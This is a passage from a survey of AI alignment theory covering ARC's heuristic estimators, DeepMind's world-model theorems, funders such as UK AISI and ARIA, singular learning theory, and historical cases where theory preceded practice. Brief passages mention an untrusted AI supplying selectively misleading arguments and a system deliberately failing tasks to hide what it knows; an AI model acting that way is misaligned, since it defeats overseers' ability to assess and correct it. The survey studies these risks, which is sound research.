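For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithm was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, the algorithm's running time grows as *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of units in a layer. Sampling time grows as *n*²/ε², so the algorithm is faster when the layers are wide enough. The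 proof covers networks built from polynomial functions, while the experiments mostly used a more common type of network.

This is the best evidence so far that heuristic estimates can beat sampling, but random networks are a favourable case. Training creates connections between a network's parts, which makes the presumption of independence fail. The algorithm also performs worse on deeper networks. As a first step towards training, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to teach one network to imitate another of a different width, but the network it imitated was also random.

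### Comparison with logical induction

A logical inductor and a heuristic estimator both assign numbers to unproved claims. The inductor relies on track records, since traders who predict well gain influence over its prices. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given the argument from independence. It would give such arguments weight only after they had succeeded many times. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument at once, because the argument reveals something about the structure of the problem.

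Suppose we want to estimate the sum of a function over 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and the first 1,000 values we check at random are all 7. A reasoner that learns from examples will expect almost every other value to be 7. A purely deductive estimator will correct only the 1,000 terms it has seen, a negligible part of the sum, until it finds a reason in the function's definition for the rest to be 7. Learning from examples is usually far more powerful, but it can't predict an exception that has never appeared. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic reasoning to need both, and worked on the deductive part because others had studied it less.

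The deductive approach has its own weakness, since valid arguments can mislead the estimator. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator begins with 0 for their sum. A proof that *A* is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which facts to present can exploit this repeatedly, and Christiano and colleagues showed that for some quantities even a debate between two sides would not lead to the right answer. This matters for alignment if an untrusted AI system supplies the arguments.

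The approach also assumes that there is usually an explanation to find. Christiano and colleagues conjectured that a suitable estimator, given all the relevant arguments, would rate no true statement as implausible, which would mean that nothing remarkable is true purely by coincidence. They thought the conjecture might be impossible to prove. If it is false, a network could behave consistently in a way that no heuristic argument explains.

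Logical induction has a precise definition, and the algorithm that provably meets it is unusable in practice. ARC's methods run on real networks, but ARC has no satisfactory definition of what they approximate. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI on program cooperation and reflective oracles, yet he and his colleagues did not present the 2022 paper as a continuation of that work. They credited the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the presumption of independence in essentially the same form in 2012. They described logical induction as related work that might help clarify the standards for judging an estimator, and said their ultimate motivation was machine learning.

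### Agents that must contain a model

The 2014 agenda asked how to build an agent with a realistic model of its world. Richens and Everitt, whom Arb Research lists among Google DeepMind's safety researchers, asked whether a capable agent needs one. Many AI systems learn by "model-free" methods, which reward good actions without building an explicit model of their effects. A system that becomes capable this way might have no model of the world, or it might have learned one implicitly.

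In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that always decides optimally after many different changes to its environment must have learned the correct causal model of that environment. An agent that is nearly optimal must have learned an approximately correct one. The theorem assumes that the changes can alter which decision is best, since otherwise one fixed habit would always work. Its basic version also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when someone bets on the weather.

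The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet. The sprinkler always wets the lawn, and without it the lawn is wet only if it rains, which happens 20 percent of the time. An experimenter turns the sprinkler on with probability *q* and tells the agent *q*. The lawn is then wet with probability *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which passes one half when *q* is 0.375, so a good agent switches its bet from "dry" to "wet" at that value. An experimenter who did not know the chance of rain could calculate it from the value of *q* at which the agent switches. Repeating this for other variables and other changes reveals the rest of the causal model.

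*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By the theorem, one can then estimate the probability of each result of each action from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as δ falls and *n* rises.

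Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70 percent of the time, and an investigator does not know this figure. The investigator tells the robot to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. A competent robot presses red if *k* is 60 and blue if *k* is 80. The investigator tries every value of *k*, finds that the robot switches from red to blue at 70, and concludes that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

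The method works even if the robot is somewhat incompetent. A robot that achieves only 80 percent of the best possible chance of success can press the wrong button only when *k* is 69 or 70, where the two outcomes are almost equally likely, so the investigator's estimate is within about one percentage point of the truth. But if the robot could handle only goals that take a single step, its choices might show that pushing the door works better than knocking, but not how often either works. A second theorem shows that the first does not extend to agents that consider only the immediate result of an action.

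Richens, Everitt and colleagues also ran their procedure on agents trained in a small simulated environment. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This held even though the agents failed badly at some goals, violating an assumption of the theorem.

### What the theorems leave open

The competence assumption is demanding because it covers every goal of a certain length, including pointless ones such as making a door open at most 70 times. No current AI system is guaranteed to meet it. The experiment suggests that the conclusion can hold even if the agent sometimes fails, but a small simulation is weak evidence about a language model working on the internet. The restriction to fully visible environments is probably easier to remove, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends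 the theorem in that direction.

A more basic objection is to the word "contain", because the theorem shows only that someone can work out a model from the agent's behavior. The agent need not store the model in one place or consult it when it plans. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers now use "world model" for many kinds of system, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Interpretability researchers would still have to find out how a particular network represents the information.

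However, the result is stronger in one respect than the classical argument for expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had probabilities and a utility function, but those probabilities can be badly wrong. Richens, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so the model they recover has to be approximately correct.

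Knowing an agent's world model could help its developers predict which plans the agent expects to work, but not which plan it wants to carry out. In the 2025 theorem, people supply the goals, whereas the 2014 agenda was about systems that pursue a goal nobody intended. The theorem also would not apply to a system that deliberately failed at some tasks to hide what it knew, because the system would no longer be competent at every goal.

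Richens and Everitt presented their 2024 result as resolving a conjecture, which they traced to Judea Pearl, that human-level AI requires causal reasoning. The 2025 paper addresses the dispute over model-free learning. Both questions come from established AI research, which helps explain why people outside alignment have used the answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes language models trained to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites the 2025 theorem as evidence that general agents need world models. The theorem supports the claim that such agents have a world model, but it does not show that developers must train one separately, since a sufficiently general agent would already have learned one.

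Researchers in agent foundations have also taken up the subject. In 2026 Alex Altair, who had described the difficulty of entering the field, published an analysis of world models in optimal agents with Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites their work alongside both papers from Google DeepMind. It calls its own results "selection theorems", a term John Wentworth introduced in 2021 for theorems about what kind of agent emerges when training or evolution selects for success.

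## New institutions for alignment theory since 2023

Kosoy, Wentworth and ARC each began their programmes with a few people, and MIRI's former researchers lost their common employer in 2024. In the same years, governments and philanthropies began funding alignment theory on a larger scale than MIRI had. Much of the money went to academics whose fields had little connection to the 2014 agenda.

### Public funding in Britain

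The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It started with just over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and fewer than one in 13 succeeded.

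Like MIRI in 2014, UK AISI deliberately chose subjects it thought other safety researchers underrated, but it could pay established academics to work on them, which MIRI could not. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris received a grant to study how rules and incentives shape the behaviour of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. These researchers can keep their university posts and publish in their own fields, as few of MIRI's staff could.

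Some of the fund's open problems come from agent foundations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* draws on Kosoy's work in calling for a language of hypotheses in which an agent can plan and learn efficiently, so that guarantees apply to both real systems and Solomonoff induction. It also covers how to detect when training gives a network an internal search process with its own goal, a problem Demski and Garrabrant had called subsystem alignment.

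UK AISI initially said applications for another round would open in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to make other academic grants.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that David Dalrymple launched in 2024. Like Soares and Fallenstein, Dalrymple wanted an exact statement of the problem before anyone built the system. Researchers would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what the grid must do. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that it meets the specification in the model. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it, but the guarantee applies to the real grid only to the extent that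 the model is accurate.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects on languages for these models and specifications. Most use logic, program verification or category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Kosoy and Fernando Rosas each received one of the grants.

ARIA then cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning research because general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, and ARIA thought it could achieve more by building tools for those systems than by investing in specialized ones. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity, under a new director, Nora Ammann. The theory contracts continued, but the programme's main subject is now whether software is correct, a question outside the 2014 agenda.

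### Independent groups

Ammann had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, originally called PIBBSS, which brings physicists, neuroscientists and other scientists into the study of intelligent behaviour. It ran its first fellowship in 2022. A later programme, *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, offered mathematicians and physicists six weeks of mentorship and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000.

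The partner in that residency, Iliad, is an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment. Its first conference, in Berkeley in August 2024, was for more than 100 people. Iliad announced speakers including Garrabrant, Wentworth, Kosoy, Tom Everitt and several researchers who study trained neural networks. It scheduled further conferences for August 2025 and August 2026. In 2026 it also began a three-month fellowship and a month-long course, which accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April. It added three more fellowship cohorts before the end of the year because, Iliad (2026) explained, "timelines are short".

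Dovetail is closer to the original subject and much smaller. Alex Altair advertised an independent fellowship in agent foundations in September 2024, and Stephen McAleese counted five people at Dovetail the following year. It remained active in 2026, with work on world models.

Timaeus, founded in 2023, adapted singular learning theory for use on neural networks, and Simplex, active by 2024, did the same with computational mechanics. In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues to found a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that the founders hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within a couple of years.

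They soon exceeded that target with the grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI about $6.9 million in its three main grants between 2016 and 2019. The funder had not changed its mind about MIRI's agenda, however. Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments on trained models. The areas it highlights include learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge).

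### Singular learning theory

Many different settings of a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can work equally well. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures the volume of settings around a good solution that work almost as well. The volume of settings whose loss (average error) is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

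Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², the values of *w* with a loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01, and λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and λ is ¼. The second range is ten times as wide, so in this sense the second solution is simpler.

Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner with *n* examples favours the solution that minimizes, to a good approximation,

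$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where *L* is the loss. Compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10 to a complex one with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 1,192 and 1,460, so the learner favours the simple solution. With 100,000 they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it favours the complex one. The change comes at about 43,000 examples and can be abrupt.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient repeatedly while training a small language model. They used the estimates to divide training into stages, which matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

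UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the same measurement could predict when a model becomes more or less honest. Nobody knows yet, because these stages concerned skills, not goals. Also, Watanabe's theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which may find different solutions.

### Computational mechanics

James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced computational mechanics in 1989 to study how much of the past a predictor has to remember. They grouped all histories that lead to the same predictions. For example, suppose a source emits zeros and ones by tossing a fair coin, except that it always emits a one after a zero. Someone who has seen a thousand symbols needs to remember only the last one, so all histories fall into two groups.

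Prediction is harder when the source has hidden states. If there are three, the best predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every symbol. Three probabilities that add up to one correspond to a point in a triangle, so each new symbol moves the point. For some sources, the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solely to predict the next symbol from such a source. They calculated the fractal beforehand, then used a linear map to find it in the network's internal activity. The world-model theorems from Google DeepMind don't show how an agent stores what it knows, and this experiment supplied an answer for one case. But its source had only three hidden states, and nobody can list the hidden states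 of the source behind ordinary text.

Neither theory requires an agent with goals, so neither would have counted as agent foundations in 2014. People now often include them in the broad sense of the term because both concern the internal structure a successful learner must have.

### Whether the programmes share a paradigm

For Kuhn, members of a scientific community share problems, methods and model solutions. The programmes compare as follows:

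| Programme | Main mathematics | Model result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 agenda | Logic and probability | Logical induction | An ideal reasoner with the desired properties |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Learning theory | Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | Low regret, preferably with an efficient algorithm |
| Natural latents | Information theory | Theorem on translating between two models | A guarantee that tolerates small errors |
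| Heuristic arguments | Probability and statistics | Estimates for wide random networks | Greater accuracy than sampling at equal cost |
| World-model theorems | Causal models and decision theory | Recovery of a model from an agent's choices | A conclusion about every sufficiently capable agent |
| Singular learning theory | Statistics and algebraic geometry | Stages in the training of a small transformer | A measurement that tracks changes in real networks |
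| Computational mechanics | Theory of random processes | The fractal inside a transformer | A predicted structure that appears in the network |

The case for a common field rests partly on shared institutions. The same people speak at Iliad's conferences, and ARIA funded both Kosoy's theory and computational mechanics. Iliad's account of its programme describes a one-month course covering AIXI, agent foundations, singular learning theory and heuristic arguments. About 20 people helped write the materials, which Iliad published with exercises and solutions. Mathematicians outside the field have begun to use them. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at Fields Academy in Toronto, lists them as suggested reading and has a week on agency and decision theory. Altair had no such course when he started in 2022.

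There is also an intellectual case, because one programme can supply what another lacks. In debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them. Some proofs show that honesty is the best strategy in debate at equilibrium, but they don't cover a system that training has not brought to equilibrium. Developers might be able to use learning theory to determine whether training has reached an equilibrium, and Resolution has made this one of its research directions.

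The case against is that the programmes share no model solution. Mastering the proofs about logical induction does not help a researcher estimate a learning coefficient. Of the 20 daily modules in Iliad's April course, one was on agent foundations and another on coherence and AIXI. That is enough to survey neighbouring subjects, but physics students spend years on the same few examples.

Most citations are between closely related work, such as Kosoy's theory and logical induction, or condensation and natural latents. Researchers in singular learning theory and computational mechanics build mainly on Watanabe and Crutchfield, who developed their theories for purposes other than alignment.

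Standards for judging the work also differ. Iliad published a volume of proceedings after its first conference and found it harder than expected to judge submissions consistently. The founders of a planned peer-reviewed journal write in *An Alignment Journal* that feedback on research forums is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They intend to pay reviewers and name them. Better review would help authors, but reviewers also need to agree on what they are looking for.

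Even within agent foundations, Altair wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, some people ask what an ideal agent should do, others ask which systems count as agents at all, and others ask how to design agents that are safe or limited. He called the subject one of the ways researchers are trying to find a paradigm. He tested his definitions on examples that included evolution, a ball rolling downhill and a bottle cap that keeps water from spilling. Researchers who shared a paradigm would already agree on whether such things are optimizers.

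The new institutions have created a common field with conferences, courses and funders, but not a shared paradigm. Although their members agree that alignment needs theory, they disagree about whether that theory should start from ideal agents or from trained networks.

### Mathematics produced by AI systems

The new groups expect AI systems to do part of the research. The founders of Resolution, then called Sequent, planned to invest heavily in automation and argued that theory allows more of it. AI systems can pursue many lines of research at once, so people need a way to tell which are promising. The founders thought "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

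Formal verification gives this argument some support. If an AI system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a small program can check every step, even if the system is unreliable. Irving (2025) invited members of the Lean community to a conference on alignment partly because they could formalize mathematical results about safety. ARIA now wants many AI agents to produce verified software and models.

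These are mostly plans. As of October 2026, no AI system was well known to have solved one of the central problems of the 2014 agenda, such as how an agent should reason about actions it will not take. AI systems should help most on questions that are already stated precisely. For example, someone could improve the bounds for Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learners or ARC's estimates for random networks, and a proof checker could confirm the improvement.

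A proof checker cannot verify that a definition captures what people mean by an agent or a correction. Much of the difficulty in agent foundations was in finding definitions that do, as the search for a corrigible utility function showed. An AI system might also suggest definitions, but people would have to judge them much as they judge each other's.

If automation works, it would weaken one reason for giving up on theory, which is that theory takes too long. Resolution's founders think superintelligence may arrive within a few years and doubt that alignment will be ready by then. Faster proofs would help them only if people can choose the right questions equally fast.

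## Historical cases in which theory came before practice

People who work on alignment theory are betting that a theory can be ready before the machines it describes. In 2015 MIRI defended this bet with examples from the history of science. It argued that deep learning was making progress on problems that researchers could already solve if they had unlimited computing power. MIRI worked on problems that nobody could solve even with that much power, because it thought a solution in principle usually had to come before a practical one.

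### The argument from precedent

MIRI's main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine, must be a hoax. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess necessarily follows from another. A person was indeed hiding inside, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, and 46 years later IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion. A programmer who knew only what Poe knew would probably not have been ready to write a practical chess program. MIRI thought AI researchers were in a similar position with alignment.

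MIRI therefore started with idealized methods and worked towards practical ones. Soares described its method in 2016 as starting with things like Solomonoff induction and "working inwards". He counted an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time as progress, because the existing ideal methods were uncomputable. Yudkowsky described similar stages for the off switch. Researchers would first recognize an open problem, then solve it for unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that worked with the machine learning methods then in use.

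*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an early essay on MIRI's approach, compared alignment to steering a rocket to the Moon. In 2018 Yudkowsky turned the comparison into a dialogue, set in a world that has aircraft but not Newton's laws or calculus. One character studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Her critic objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. She replies that anyone who knew how to get there would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. The cannonball stands for tiling agents, and the missing calculus stands for logical uncertainty.

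Newton could check his theory of gravity against the Moon, which was already in orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth 3,600 times less than the apple does, and this is roughly what Newton found. Nobody who studied tiling agents had a self-improving machine to check their theory against.

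### Turing's machine, 1936

MIRI also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who developed a theory of computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. In 1936 "computers" were mostly clerks who followed written rules, and businesses used punched-card machines for sorting and adding. Turing wanted to settle whether there is a mechanical procedure for deciding if any given statement of logic is provable, a question David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928.

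Turing had to define "mechanical procedure" to show that no such procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. He broke a clerk's work into its smallest steps: read a symbol, write a symbol, move one square along a tape, and switch between a limited number of mental states. He then described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and does what that machine would do.

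The first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory did so in Manchester in June 1948, 12 years after Turing's paper. Historians disagree about how much the paper influenced the design. John von Neumann, whose 1945 report made the stored-program design widely known, had read Turing's paper. But engineers also had a practical reason to store programs, since setting up an earlier machine for a new problem could take days.

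Turing had two good signs that he was making progress. Hilbert and Ackermann's question had a definite answer, and Church reached the same answer from a very different definition. Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions, which is strong evidence that both capture what people mean by a mechanical procedure.

### Shannon on chess and communication

When Shannon wrote about chess, players had centuries of recorded games, and Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine that could play one simple endgame. Shannon's ideal method works backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. He estimated that a typical game allows about 10¹²⁰ sequences of moves, so no machine could examine them all.

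Claude Shannon spent most of his 1950 paper on chess describing a practical substitute for the ideal method of searching every line of play to the end of the game. The program looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is, partly by counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Deep Blue followed the same plan, with much faster hardware and better estimates. Chess is a weaker precedent than MIRI suggested, because the ideal method and a workable approximation appeared in the same paper. Programmers could also measure their progress by having their programs play games.

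Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is a better example. Engineers already ran telegraph, telephone and radio networks, and dealt with noise by using more power or repeating the message. If a channel flips 11 percent of its bits, sending each bit three times and taking the majority value still leaves 3.4 percent of them wrong. More repetition reduces the errors further, but the transmission rate falls towards zero.

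Shannon proved that the sender can make errors as rare as desired without this slowdown, at any rate below the channel's capacity. For a channel that flips each bit with probability *p*, the capacity is

$$C = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

message bits per transmitted bit. With *p* = 0.11 this is about 0.5, so slightly more than two transmitted bits per message bit are enough, provided the sender encodes long blocks together. Shannon proved that suitable codes exist but did not supply a usable one. Engineers first came close to the limit with practical codes in 1993, 45 years later. At every stage they could calculate how far their best code fell short.

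### Quantum error correction

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. At the time, experimenters could barely carry out a single logical operation, and many physicists doubted that a large machine could ever work. Noise disturbs qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and so does reading them to look for errors. The usual remedy of keeping spare copies doesn't work either, because it is impossible to copy an unknown quantum state.

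Shor published a way around this in 1995, with a code that spreads the information in one qubit over nine. A simpler three-qubit code shows part of the idea. The machine checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without reading any of their values. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped and the machine flips it back.

Within about two years of Shor's 1995 code, several groups had proved that repeated encoding can make a quantum computation as reliable as desired if the hardware's error rate is below some threshold. Suppose each layer of encoding turns an error rate of *p* into 100*p*². A rate of 0.1 percent falls to 0.01 percent after one layer and 0.0001 percent after two, but a rate of 2 percent rises to 4 percent. The threshold in this example is 1 percent, so experimenters would aim for an error rate below that. In 2024,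 researchers at Google reported that each increase in the size of their code roughly halved the error rate of a stored qubit.

Quantum error correction is the best precedent for MIRI's approach, because the theory concerned the reliability of machines that nobody could yet build. However, physicists already had a well-tested account of how qubits behave and how noise affects them.

### Steam engines and deep learning

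*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that practice usually comes before theory, often by decades. Thomas Savery invented a steam engine in the late 1690s, Thomas Newcomen followed in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s by adding a separate chamber for condensing the steam. Sadi Carnot did not begin to explain the limits of such engines until the 1820s. Thermodynamics found a firm footing after 1850, according to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*.

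The inventors did use some science. As Crawford (2018) points out, they needed to know about atmospheric pressure, which Denis Papin and others had demonstrated, but they needed thermodynamics only to make an engine as efficient as possible. Carnot's reasoning implies that an engine running between 100°C and 20°C can turn at most about 21 percent of its heat into work. Watt was a friend of Joseph Black, who had measured the heat involved in boiling and condensing, though people still dispute how much Black's research contributed to the separate condenser.

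"Alignment needs empirical evidence" also argues that theory rarely gets far alone, because the number of possible next steps in an argument grows exponentially and, without evidence to correct them, small errors accumulate until the conclusion is worthless. Fields that lack such evidence tend to split into schools that elaborate their founders' ideas. The essay tentatively counts present-day particle physics among these fields, despite its mathematical talent, because new experimental evidence is scarce. It allows for exceptions, such as James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which came decades before radio.

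The essay proposes deliberately producing deception and similar faults in present-day models that are too weak to be dangerous, and building a theory of alignment from the results, rather than waiting for practice to produce one. A 50-year gap between practice and theory, like the one between Watt and Carnot, would probably be fatal if it followed the first superintelligence. The proposal depends on weak models failing in the same ways as strong ones, which MIRI doubted.

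Deep learning is the more awkward case for MIRI because it concerns AI itself. MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that researchers were building better neural networks without knowing why they worked so well. The standard mathematical bounds did not explain why a network large enough to memorize its training data would do well on new data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers could memorize random labels, although the same networks handled new images well when trained on real labels.

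Neural network researchers had still relied on older theory. Language models, for instance, learn by reducing a measure of error that comes from Shannon's work on communication. MIRI conceded that these researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, but they would have lacked some useful diagnostic ideas, such as checking for possibilities that a system gives zero probability and so can never learn. This is a realistic account of how theory helps engineers, but the benefit is more modest than MIRI had hoped.

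### AIXI's record in practice

AIXI is the nearest precedent, since agent foundations began as an attempt to repair it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, studied under Marcus Hutter and developed AIXI into a general account of machine intelligence in his doctoral thesis. According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders named the thesis as one of four signs that it was time to begin work on artificial general intelligence, and MIRI took this as a case of theory preparing the ground for practice. But DeepMind's first famous system, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, combined a neural network with a 1989 method of learning from rewards. AIXI may have convinced the founders that the problem was well defined, but it did not give them a method for solving it.

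The most direct attempt to use AIXI was a program that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues described in 2011. It replaced the set of all possible programs with simple predictors that look back a limited number of steps, and exhaustive planning with a random sample of possible futures. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man, but neural networks soon learned much harder games. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and others at Google DeepMind, including Hutter, trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, using the output of randomly generated programs as training data.

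These projects show that people can build systems with AIXI in mind, but they don't show that the theory helps anyone fix or avoid faults. Daniel Dewey had found such evidence missing in 2017. Soares had replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used.

This reply is plausible, but it weakens the argument from precedent. If a complete theory of an ideal agent is little more useful than the ideas it combines, a complete theory of embedded agents will be useful only if it contains new ideas. Logical induction was new, but it was no more useful in practice than AIXI. AIXI's clearest use has been in theoretical work, where researchers found the problems of embedded agents by asking where AIXI fails.

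In a discussion of *what just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, one participant suggested that a solution to agent foundations might change how people think about AI, as expected utility theory changed how many people think about decisions. A theory can have this influence without being used to design any system, but then it is very hard to tell whether it has made any AI system safer.

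### What the successful theories had in common

MIRI wrote that many people who set out to provide the foundations of a new field had succeeded, but it did not count those who failed. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted whirls in an invisible fluid, and his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait spent years classifying knots. Their work helped found a branch of mathematics, but Thomson was wrong about atoms. From the late 1950s John McCarthy and others tried to give computers common sense by writing it down in formal logic, but the systems that now come closest learned from data instead. A list of successes cannot show how often the approach works, because historians would celebrate the same few successes whether there had been ten attempts or a thousand.

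The list is more useful for seeing what the successes shared:

| Theory | What it described | How people judged progress | Years to a working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's machine | A clerk following rules | Agreement with other definitions | 12 |
| Computer chess | A game with fixed rules | Games won | 46 |
| Communication | Channels with measurable noise | Distance from capacity | 45 |
| Quantum error correction | Qubits with known physics | Error rate compared with the threshold | 29 |
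| Agent foundations | Advanced agents of any design | Properties proved, and researchers' own judgment | None by 2026 |

Agent foundations had precisely stated problems and rigorous proofs. Its work on logical uncertainty also had something like the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of computability, since a single condition implied many properties that people had proposed separately. But it lacked a fixed target, because MIRI wanted results that would hold for any design of advanced AI. Shannon had been able to get from perfect chess to a method that looks a few moves ahead, but when neural networks became the likely design for advanced AI, nobody had a similar way to get from the theorems to a network.

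MIRI could answer that probability theory, its favourite comparison, has no fixed target either. Mathematicians used probability for centuries without secure foundations and kept running into paradoxes. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how the chord is chosen. Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms removed the confusion by requiring mathematicians to specify the method of choosing first. MIRI hoped to provide similar foundations for logical uncertainty and decision theory.

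But gamblers, insurers and astronomers had long agreed on the answers to many particular probability problems. Any acceptable axioms of probability had to give two fair dice a 1 in 36 chance of both landing on six. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, so they have no such shared answer to test a theory against.

MIRI had noticed this difficulty before its 2014 agenda. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), it described how Judea Pearl and others turned the old philosophical question of how to learn what causes what into mathematics, which engineers then built into software. It warned that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out than at turning mathematics into engineering. Shannon and Shor had little philosophy to turn into mathematics, because their problems came from a game, a telephone network and a physical theory.

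The successes also took a long time. If agent foundations needed as long as quantum error correction, a programme begun in 2014 would produce its first working system in 2043. Most of these theories also had users who could tolerate failure, since a chess program can lose thousands of games and a sender can repeat a garbled message. The Manhattan Project is closer to what MIRI had in mind, because the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, worked. But by then physicists had been running reactors since 1942 and had measured how uranium and plutonium behave.

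## Competing explanations of the retreat

Earlier theories often took decades to become useful, so agent foundations may have run out of time. Some people instead attribute the retreat to flaws in the ideas, the success of deep learning, or the way MIRI organized the work. Others deny that the research retreated.

### Doubts that there is a theory to find

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, an overview of the debate that followed. He used it for the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Biologists rely on fitness just as heavily, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness from a short formula, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.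 For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene helps people survive malaria but is of little use where there is no malaria.

Ngo thought intelligence was probably more like fitness, because humans, animals and neural networks all think in messy ways. He therefore doubted that anyone would find a simple, powerful theory of intelligence or an ideal decision theory. He did not count AIXI as such a theory because it works by brute force. If he was right, researchers could keep proving theorems about ideal agents without learning much about real ones.

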